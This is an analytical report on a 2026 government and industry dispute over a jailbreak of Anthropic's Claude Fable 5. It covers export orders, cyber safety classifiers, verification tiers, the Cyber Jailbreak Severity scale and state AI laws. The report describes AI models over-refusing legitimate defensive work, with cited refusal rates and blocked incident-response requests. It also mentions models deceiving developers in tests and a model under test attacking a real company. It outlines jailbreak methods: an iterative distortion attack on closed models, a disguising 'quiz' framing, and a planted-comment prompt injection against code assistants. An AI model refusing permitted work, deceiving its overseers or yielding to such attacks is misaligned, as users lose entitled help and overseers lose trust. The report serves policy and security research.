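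Accounts also differ on how much time Anthropic had. NDTV, summarizing Politico, describes about 24 hours of attempts to persuade the company to take Fable down. In Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*, a source close to Anthropic says officials gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the danger. According to The Decoder, the 90 minutes began with the formal order, at about 5:20 p.m. Some officials were frustrated that they couldn't immediately reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company's side says he was on the phone within an hour. Most of these sources are anonymous and had reason to blame the other side, so the public record doesn't establish who was more at fault.

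Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor. The company had clashed with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and officials had recently objected to its giving a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. The jailbreak may therefore have mattered more to the administration than one at a company it trusted.

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, doubts that either strict or loose controls can solve the underlying problem. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that loose controls let rivals obtain dangerous technology, while strict ones cost US companies revenue and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. He also rejects the idea that companies can permanently fix such flaws, as does Anthropic, which said that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially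 halt new model releases.

### What the order did to research

One researcher told Ynetnews (*US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test*) that Fable had noticeably sped up her work in the day and a half she had it. She objected to losing it without warning or a clear date for its return. American researchers also lost access, although the order didn't apply to them.

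She was using Fable as a tool, but the shutdown also affected people who wanted to attack it. While officials and security experts argued about how serious Amazon's finding was, outside researchers without special access could not check it on Fable itself and could only try similar requests on other models.

The order also affected researchers inside Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the June 26 letter, which removed the license requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, so they had needed a license for two weeks. It is reasonable to infer that this disrupted some of Anthropic's safety testing, but no public account describes a particular project that stopped.

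*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration cast Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" after she assessed the jailbreak for Anthropic. She has served on several government advisory boards and could probably withstand this, but a younger researcher who hopes for government work might turn down a similar request. This is an inference, since nobody has publicly said they refused to review a flaw because of how officials treated her.

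Security experts also feared that the order would make companies less willing to let researchers use or test their models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it. Alex Stamos, who organized the letter and later reviewed Cathedral's findings about Anthropic, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against defensive security research with American models. The signatures show widespread concern but aren't evidence that companies have changed their behavior.

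Anthropic had invited extensive testing before the launch, but this did not prevent the order. A company might conclude that each new tester could find a reason to recall its product, and respond by inviting fewer testers, choosing only people it trusts, or demanding stricter confidentiality. However, a company with no outside tests would have had less evidence to offer in the negotiations that followed.

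Anthropic's response is evidence against the more pessimistic prediction. On June 30 it announced a new HackerOne program through which researchers can report ways of getting Fable to help with cyberattacks, and a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also trained a new safety classifier to block Amazon's technique. But this is only one company's response, and others may have become more cautious without announcing it.

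Researchers have more reason to think about whom they tell about a jailbreak. Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to take part in the new federal clearinghouse for AI vulnerabilities. Someone who privately reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should therefore expect officials to hear about it. Many researchers would welcome that, especially if they feared the company would ignore them. But a researcher who expects the government to respond by withdrawing the model might hesitate to report a jailbreak, particularly if her work depends on that model.

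Companies could also use reports against competitors. Amazon invests in Anthropic, and there is no evidence that it wanted to harm the company. Still, developers have now seen that a complaint to the White House can help get another company's model withdrawn. Coordinated disclosure usually gives the developer time to fix a flaw before others act on it, but here the government acted three days after the launch.

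Export controls have hindered security research before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and technology with military uses, added controls on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who helped the United States renegotiate them, writes that the wording was so broad that it accidentally covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Negotiators eventually won exemptions for defensive work. Lutnick's order had no comparable exemption, so it applied the same restriction to foreign spies and to foreign researchers who wanted to find and report flaws in Fable.

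### Government vetting before release

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to let officials examine powerful models before their public release. Under its voluntary framework, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers may give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A classified benchmarking process determines which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their hacking abilities.

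Agencies had until August 1 to set up the process and define the term. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that Commerce acted against Anthropic before anyone had set a threshold. Anthropic therefore had no published standard to compare Amazon's finding with.

The government took a gentler approach to OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

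OpenAI agreed and announced the limited release on June 26. It gave officials the names of customers, and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The company said it did not want this to become the "long-term default". The limits ended in July. A White House official told Axios that the government had not given OpenAI approval, because OpenAI didn't need any (*Scoop*, July 8, 2026).

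That is true of the executive order, but a company could reasonably doubt it was free to refuse. The request came less than two weeks after the action against Anthropic. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary path. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan add that the government could favor some companies over others because there are no published criteria or appeal process.

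This kind of vetting can help researchers indirectly. OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the wider launch of GPT-5.6, which gave it a chance to fix flaws while few people could exploit them. But a limited release also delays independent testing. Academics who study prompt injection would normally start on launch day. Those who didn't work for an approved customer had to wait until the limits ended, and there was no published procedure for requesting earlier access.

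### The decision to keep the evaluation method secret

In early August, Semafor reported that the White House had talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about its framework for evaluating models' cybersecurity risks but did not plan to publish the details. AI safety advocates objected, and Semafor's columnist acknowledged that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars, and that secrecy does little for public confidence.

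The column still defended the decision, arguing that the science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe, so the government isn't hiding a reliable test. In practice, early access lets officials learn which hacking abilities are coming and prepare to use them or defend against them. They would want to keep that knowledge from other countries. Secrecy also helps with any test, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them.

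These are good reasons to keep the test tasks and results secret, but they don't justify hiding the whole method. A driving examiner can publish the required skills and the pass mark without revealing the route. If the government did something similar, researchers could judge whether a jailbreak was likely to cross its threshold and point out dangers the tests missed. Such criticism would be especially useful while the tests are immature.

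More openness would also make it easier to question which models the government vets. Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier models from US developers. Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that reproduced Fable's exploit in Anthropic's tests, would then not be vetted.

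## Classifiers that block security work, and a scale for rating jailbreaks

Claude Fable 5 went back into service on July 1, 2026 with a new safety classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the technique Amazon's researchers reported. Within days, the company also published a list of the security work that Fable's classifiers block, which matters to researchers who use Fable as a tool, and a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. During the dispute over the export order, companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. The scale matters to researchers who attack Fable because publishing a jailbreak can raise its rating.

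### What the classifiers block

A safety classifier learns from examples which requests and answers to block. In August 2026, Anthropic revised Fable's biology classifier by rewriting a document that describes allowed and blocked content, asking experts to comment, making new training data from the document and retraining the classifier. A classifier trained this way only approximates the written rules, so it blocks some content that the rules allow and lets through some that they prohibit.

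For security work, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that the same help serves attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended response on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data off its owner's devices | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounties, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block |
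| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The second row includes much adversarial research. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this work every day, but says it expects to block it until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

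The academic who tests code assistants with a planted comment would run into this quickly. Asking Fable to write the comment would be asking for help with red-teaming. The comment also sends files to an outside address, which looks like the data theft in the first row, even though the files are dummies and the machine is hers. Fable would be more likely to help her repair a faulty approval check, because that is ordinary secure coding.

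The rule on finding flaws is harder to apply. Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that many other models could also find, since defenders then gain more than attackers, but it wants to block searches for flaws that only a top expert could find. When a user asks Fable to look through code, nobody yet knows what flaws it contains or how hard they will be to find.

### The safety margin and its cost

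In a hypothetical set of 1,000 security requests, 10 would help a criminal. A classifier that stops only the most suspicious requests might catch 8 of the 10 and block 20 harmless ones, while a more cautious setting might catch all 10 but block 200. Every developer faces this tradeoff. Anthropic calls the extra blocked requests a safety margin, and it made Fable 5's margin larger than that of any earlier model.

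The margin also makes many jailbreaks less useful. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only harmless work that Anthropic had blocked out of caution, and Anthropic puts Amazon's technique in this group. More serious jailbreaks unlock dangerous behavior.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that developers often have to block some benign requests to withstand strong attacks. It describes a method that Britain's AI Security Institute developed in February 2026 for attacking closed models. Attackers normally learn little from such models because the models refuse all harmful prompts alike. The institute's method distorts the prompts at random until some get through, and uses the share that get through as a score. The attacker then removes the distortion step by step, adjusting the attack text to keep the score high, until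 the prompts read normally and still work. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

The classifier added in July blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase.

When a classifier stops a request to Fable, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic tells people who do security work to expect this often. A researcher who tests Fable with a script that sends 1,000 prompts may therefore collect a few hundred answers from Opus, and will attribute Opus's failures to Fable unless the script also records the notices.

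### Complaints from defenders

Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. That month Willison (2026) agreed with Katie Moussouris that it was absurd to restrict a model for fixing code, because security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes its author's July conversation with Fable, which the classifier switched to Opus 4.8 after a question about recent literature on jailbreaks.

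Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had a more urgent problem in July, when it was investigating a break-in that OpenAI says was driven by a combination of OpenAI's own models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff had to submit attack commands and exploit code from their logs to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign uses of Fable, so by its own standard at least some of these blocks were probably mistakes.

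OpenCode, an open platform for developers, ran into the same problem in October after intruders stole its keys to several AI services. The Russian site 72news, citing Axios, reports that leading models helped with the investigation at first but refused once staff uploaded code that might be malicious. OpenCode continued only after OpenAI gave it special access with fewer restrictions.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) measured how often AI models refused requests in 2,390 exchanges from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the time overall, but 43.8% of the time for system hardening (closing off weaknesses in advance) and 34.3% for malware analysis. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" made a refusal 2.72 times more likely, even when the students had explained that they were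 defending.

In the competition, the models never refused to analyze logs. Hugging Face's logs were full of real attack code, which may explain why it fared worse. Campbell's data comes from students and predates Fable, so it can't show how often Fable refuses professional researchers. It is still good evidence that a request's wording can matter more than its purpose.

Developers answer that they can't see a user's purpose, much as the App Association argued about suspensions. According to Anthropic, a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who does the work and under what authorization, so a model that ignores a user's unproven claim isn't necessarily badly designed. This is a strong reason to block a working exploit but a weak reason to block a question about published research, since answering it would do little harm even if a criminal asked.

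Researchers reply that they often need the exploit. In July, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported their argument that a suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice, and that a controlled attack is the way to find out. Testers also use such attacks to check that a patch works. But some researchers told reporters that the filters hardly affected them, because they used AI to explain unfamiliar code or write small tools and looked for the flaws themselves.

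### Access for verified professionals

If a prompt can't prove authorization, a company can check the person beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programs that do this.

In July, Anthropic's program covered only Opus and Sonnet models, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, so it didn't help people whose work Fable blocked. In October, the company added Mythos and created three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

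| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, red-teaming, exploit development | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, after a review with the US government | 25 |

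A student or independent researcher can get Defense Access by paying for a plan and showing a government photo ID. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. From December 15, 2026, this tier will no longer accept API keys, so anyone who runs tests by script will need a more complex login method.

Individuals cannot get access for exploit development. A university may apply for Red Team Access, but an in-house team must document its organization's security program, for example with a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also name its leader, state its approximate size and supply evidence such as professional certifications or published research. A university with a large security department might meet these requirements, but a doctoral student and her supervisor probably couldn't. A small testing firm needs at least two certified testers and a year-old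 business registration. These requirements are sensible for identifying a professional consultancy but poorly suited to academic research.

An organization's location can also affect whether it gets access. In October, Anthropic listed reasons for refusing an organization, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the organization to share its access. Anthropic named no countries, but a laboratory whose government can demand such access would probably struggle to get approved. The company is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

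Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. For people who use Claude through the code assistant Cursor, only an organization's administrator can apply, and the verified model runs without Cursor's privacy mode, according to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*. The loss of privacy is a real drawback for someone studying an unpublished flaw, because the flaw could be worth a lot to a thief.

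OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program also has levels. SecurityLab reports that approved users can look for flaws, analyze malware, reverse-engineer programs and check patches, but need further approval to develop exploits. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, employer, work and account security. Specialists complained that a model might fully answer a request one day and refuse it the next, even after a company had verified them. Anthropic similarly warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

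Verification also doesn't meet the needs of people who study the models themselves. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, including its ban on unauthorized jailbreaks. A verified researcher may use Claude to attack software she has permission to test, but she needs separate permission to attack Claude's safeguards. Because her account has looser safeguards than an ordinary one, her results also wouldn't show what other customers can get Claude to do.

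### Moving to open-weight models

Hugging Face finished its analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. No outside company could block the requests, and the attack data and credentials in the logs never left Hugging Face's systems. SecurityLab reports that other teams did the same, and that the head of one security firm thinks American restrictions push law-abiding researchers toward Chinese models.

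Talos, Cisco's security research group, considers this unrealistic for most security teams that want a near-frontier model, because of the computing power and skilled staff it requires. Hugging Face already had both. The choice is easier for researchers who need less powerful models.

An open-weight model can replace Fable as a tool but not as the model being tested. The academic could use GLM to write her planted comment, but she would still have to test it on Claude Code. Criminals can also download GLM, so Fable's classifiers keep dangerous help from them only where Fable is clearly better than the open alternatives.

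### Reporting a Fable 5 jailbreak

On June 30 Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for reporting potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Ways of revealing Claude's system prompt (its standing instructions) don't count, because Anthropic publishes the prompt.

The two announcements of the program mention neither a reward nor rules on publication. Anthropic's separate bounty for biological jailbreaks specifies both. The company pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and gives participants free access to a model for authorized testing. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix.

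Researchers would benefit if the Fable program permitted testing equally explicitly, though many would object to the same secrecy. The usage policy bans unauthorized jailbreaks, so a researcher would be wise to get written permission before starting.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers can't expect to eliminate jailbreaks, so they need a way to decide which reports to handle first. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof, summarized by Resilient Cyber, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

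Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and still called it an early draft in late November 2026. The rating comes from adding scores on four axes:

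- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score is 4, for output at the level of an expert or that greatly speeds up experts' work. A zero here ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- Breadth measures how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
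- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if combining it with another jailbreak makes it much more dangerous.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A public prompt that turns off safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

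Another example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java component that many programs use to keep logs. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* explains that the flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. The capability gain is large, and reviewers would also have a reason to raise the final level, because the flaw was new, critical and in software used almost everywhere. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak has zero capability gain and drops to CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

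Because this baseline moves, Fable's jailbreaks get lower ratings if competitors release models with weaker safeguards, even though the jailbreaks produce the same dangerous output. The lower rating accurately measures what one jailbreak adds, but it would be a misleading measure of how dangerous the models are overall.

### How publication changes the rating

In a hypothetical case, a researcher gets Fable to write exploits for several kinds of website flaw by presenting each request as a quiz for apprentice beekeepers. For simplicity, each axis in this example runs from 0 to 4, and totals of 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 correspond to CJS-1 through CJS-4. These bands are illustrative and may differ from Anthropic's.

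The exploits save a competent attacker some time but need checking, so capability gain is 2. Breadth is also 2. The quiz usually works by the second try, so ease of weaponization is 3. The researcher needed months to find the technique and has told only Anthropic, which trusts her to keep it confidential, so discoverability is 0. The total is 7, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-2.

She then posts the full prompt online, which raises discoverability to 4, the total to 11 and the rating to CJS-3. With other bands, the level might stay the same, but publication can only raise the total. Because the result is a floor, reviewers couldn't lower it on the grounds that she had published to help defenders.

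The rating is higher once a researcher publishes the prompt because people who could never have found it can then copy it. Publication also lets other researchers check the finding and test their own models, but the scale doesn't measure these benefits. That is reasonable for a measure of danger, as long as nobody uses the rating to judge the researcher.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, and it has promised to tell the government about significant ones. If officials also use the ratings to decide when to restrict a model, publishing a jailbreak could help trigger a restriction that a private report would not. A company could then cite the published jailbreak's higher rating as evidence that the researcher acted irresponsibly, even if she published only after the company had ignored her for months.

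The discoverability rule also relies on the term "trusted reporter", which Anthropic doesn't define, so two researchers who keep the same jailbreak confidential could get different scores if the company knows only one of them. If a trusted reporter keeps a very easily found jailbreak confidential, it could earn the full score for being nearly public or zero for being confidential. The full score makes more sense, since others could still easily find the jailbreak.

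CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, handles this better. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* separates a flaw's fixed qualities from the threat, which changes over time. Unless someone supplies information about the threat, the score, from 0 to 10, reflects the worst-case threat. Publication therefore can't raise a flaw's score above that default, though evidence of a lower threat can reduce it. Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10 because CVSS rates the flaw itself, while Anthropic's scale rates what a jailbreak adds. Anthropic could rate what a jailbreak unlocks separately from how widely the technique has spread, so that publication would change only the second rating.

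CVSS also shows how people can misuse a severity score. Resilient Cyber notes that US federal agencies long used it to set repair deadlines, although it gave little indication of whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or could even reach it. A recent government directive replaced that approach with one that takes those factors into account. Anthropic's scale has a similar gap, because a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot could get the same rating as a jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers.

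### Who should own the scale

The companies drafting the scale have an interest in low ratings for their own models. The scale's first axis closely follows Anthropic's defense in June that weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. By that test, Amazon's finding would have scored at or near zero. Comparing against other models is still sensible, but the company shouldn't be the only one to choose the models or run the tests.

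CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Security Agency (NSA) collect reports, reproduce jailbreaks, rate them and authorize public disclosure. One of the four axes in its own rating scale, diffusion, distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a ready-made prompt, which would give researchers a reason to describe a method without releasing text that anyone can copy. But the NSA also has uses for hacking abilities, so it might prefer to keep some jailbreaks secret. A researcher who thought her finding had been rated wrongly would have few options, because the same officials would control both ratings and publication.

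Resilient Cyber recommends an independent industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that maintains well-known lists of software risks. OWASP is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities, now at version 0.8. The Resilient Cyber author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA, so the author has a stake in the recommendation and the companies would keep some influence. An independent body is still the best of the three options for researchers, provided it lets them submit evidence and challenge ratings. Companies and governments could both use the ratings, but neither would have the final say over them.

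## US rules for frontier developers and their effect on outside researchers

A California law already required Anthropic to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, including some cyberattacks, when the company gave Claude Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin in June 2026. New York, Illinois and Connecticut have passed related laws. All four states regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. None of these laws permits or forbids outside testing, but they can affect research because the companies they regulate decide which prompts to block and which accounts to close.

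### Who the laws cover and what they require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. The other three states use the same two thresholds. A university that only tests a finished model is not a frontier developer.

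A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document explains how the company decides which abilities could lead to a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it uses third parties to check its work. Before releasing a model, the company must summarize its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also notify the state of "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by losing control of a model.

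New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of this but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual audit. The frontier provisions of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) are much narrower. They protect employees who warn about catastrophic risks but don't require a framework or any measures against cyberattacks.

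The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would instead cover companies whose computing power cost at least $5 million for one model and at least $100 million for all the models they developed in the past year. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported support from both parties, but FastDemocracy's *HB 4668* (2025) lists no action after June 25, 2025.

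| | Status | Main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Framework, release reports, whistleblower protection | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Framework, release reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Framework, release reports, whistleblower protection, annual audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
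| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Frontier section in force since October 2026 | Whistleblower protection | None | $1,000 per violation |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Not passed | Safety protocol, reports every 90 days, whistleblower protection, annual audit | Developer sets its own conditions | $1 million per violation |

In California, New York and Illinois, a company can give outside evaluators an unreleased model without first publishing a release report, because the laws don't count this as deployment. If a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, the company doesn't have to report it as an incident. Both exceptions mainly help testers the company has invited.

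New York also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. The exemption only frees them from the act's own duties. Anthropic could still close the account of the academic who planted a comment in a repository, even if she worked at an accredited university in New York.

She would benefit a little from the requirement that frontier developers publish a way for people to contact them. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, but her leaked dummy files harmed nobody and wouldn't qualify. Some real attacks may not qualify either. The Institute for Law and AI examined an incident in which a model under test unexpectedly attacked a real company, and found it unclear whether the state laws applied.

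### What counts as a cyberattack

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. One of its clauses covers a model that carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". None of the three laws defines "cyberattack". Connecticut has a similar clause but defines the word, while Michigan's bill leaves it undefined and covers attacks that a model merely assists.

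| | California, New York and Illinois | Connecticut | Michigan bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a single incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Link between developer and harm | Developer's activity "materially contributes" | Same | Developer's activity "results in" the harm |
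| Model's part in the attack | Acts without meaningful human oversight | Same | Conducts or assists the attack |
| Meaning of "cyberattack" | Undefined | Access without authorization or beyond it, plus damage to the integrity or availability of data or a system | Undefined |

Under the rules for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois, "cyberattack" could include an authorized security test if an AI agent runs it without meaningful human oversight. For example, a dairy might hire a security firm to test its refrigeration controls, and the firm might leave an AI agent looking for a way in overnight with nobody watching. That agent may well lack meaningful oversight. The test would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk only because nobody expects it to injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

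Under Connecticut's definition, the agent's test isn't a cyberattack, even if it accidentally stops the refrigerators, because the dairy authorized the agent to enter the systems in the contract. If the agent strayed into a supplier's network and deleted data there, that would be a cyberattack because it would exceed the agent's authorization.

Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack also requires damage to the integrity or availability of data or a system. An agent that broke in and only copied files would not meet it, though a separate part of the same clause covers theft. The academic's test falls outside the definition on both grounds, because she owned the machine and the assistant altered nothing. The definition concerns what a model does to a computer, so it doesn't determine whether a researcher may jailbreak the model.

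Michigan's bill comes closest to describing the requests that security researchers make. If someone asks a model for help with each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack probably falls outside the autonomous-conduct clause in the four enacted laws, because a human is directing the work. Michigan's bill would count the model's assistance. However, harm inflicted by another person counts only if the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely, which could exclude trivial help.

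### How a law about catastrophes could block an ordinary request

In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills from seven states, including the four that became law. It found that none regulates researchers or contains a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses a frontier model. It argues that the laws could still make developers refuse more of this work.

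The casualty thresholds are far above anything an authorized test would cause. But a developer has to look for and restrict abilities that could lead to an attack of that scale before one happens. A model that can break into a dairy's refrigeration controls might also be able to break into a power station's. If the company can't tell from a request which one the user is attacking, it is safest to block both. As Disclose.io points out, most of the bills give the company no reason to check first whether the user has permission.

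The statutes also make a filter harder to relax. In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, even if nobody was harmed. If a company's framework promises to block requests for working exploits, a voluntary filter becomes a legal commitment. The company can change the promise, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Some companies may prefer vague promises, which would give them more freedom to make exceptions for researchers but tell the public less.

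Disclose.io presents the effect on research as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies refused requests for offensive hacking before anyone drafted these laws. California's SB 53 includes a finding that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. Eight months before California enacted SB 53, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025) described models that developers had trained to decline harmful requests.

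A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, which is another reason to doubt that the laws have had much effect so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce its law. A company that expects weak enforcement has little reason to turn away paying customers.

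The wording of the enacted laws also gives companies little justification for many refusals. A penetration tester who reads each answer before sending the next request is supervising the model. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, so a company can't easily cite this risk to justify refusing to explain a published exploit. Disclose.io's argument is strongest for autonomous agents, which can chain many harmless-looking steps into an attack without a person checking them.

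The June 2026 export order had a much clearer effect, since Anthropic added a stricter classifier before Fable returned to service. There is no similar public evidence connecting a state law to a particular filter. Researchers could look for such evidence by sending the same authorized requests to the same model version before and after New York's law takes effect in January 2027. They would still have to rule out other reasons for changes to the company's filters, so an internal document citing the law as a reason for a filter change would be stronger evidence.

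### Why a definition protects less than a safe harbor

Suppose a town requires landlords to prevent "noise" and defines the word to exclude piano practice before 8 p.m. A landlord doesn't have to stop a tenant from practicing in the afternoon, but the lease can still forbid it. To protect the tenant, the town would have to bar landlords from evicting people for afternoon practice.

Under Connecticut's definition, an authorized test isn't a cyberattack, but a developer may still block it or close the tester's account. A safe harbor would restrict how the developer could treat the tester. Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's wording to other legislators but notes that no state has adopted a safe harbor.

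The wording has even less effect in Connecticut than this recommendation suggests, because the state doesn't require companies to plan for catastrophic risks. The definition there mainly helps determine which employee warnings the law protects. It would matter more in California, New York or Illinois, where it could narrow the risks a framework must address.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed putting a safe harbor for AI researchers into law. Such a law could bar lawsuits against authorized testers more easily than it could make companies' models answer their prompts, because a classifier that screens prompts has no access to the contract between a tester and a client. A right to answers would require verifying researchers in advance, which would have the same drawbacks for independent researchers as the companies' own programs.

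### What NIST's guidance would have developers do

California, New York and Illinois require a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. Voluntary guidance from NIST can therefore become part of a document that the developer must legally follow.

NIST's draft on misuse risk gives developers seven objectives, including measuring misuse risk, reducing it before release, and monitoring and responding to misuse afterward. It focuses on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what attackers could already do. A developer that applied this idea carefully would have less reason to stop its model from giving help that any ordinary security tool can provide.

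The draft gives outsiders several roles. Third-party evaluators and auditors can supply information that developers lack and help hold them accountable. Academics and other external researchers can develop safeguards and better ways to measure risk, and users can report "model flaws". NIST also admits that organizations may be unable to replicate a real attacker's skills, time and resources, which is a good reason to let many different people test a model.

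The Federation of American Scientists praised the guidance's openness to external scrutiny. But a developer following the objective on monitoring misuse could suspend the researchers whose reports the guidance encourages. Because the guidance is voluntary, those researchers couldn't use it to get their accounts back.

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) addresses a wider audience. It adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework for organizations that use AI or face attacks that use it. The draft covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. The academic's work on planted comments would help with securing AI systems.

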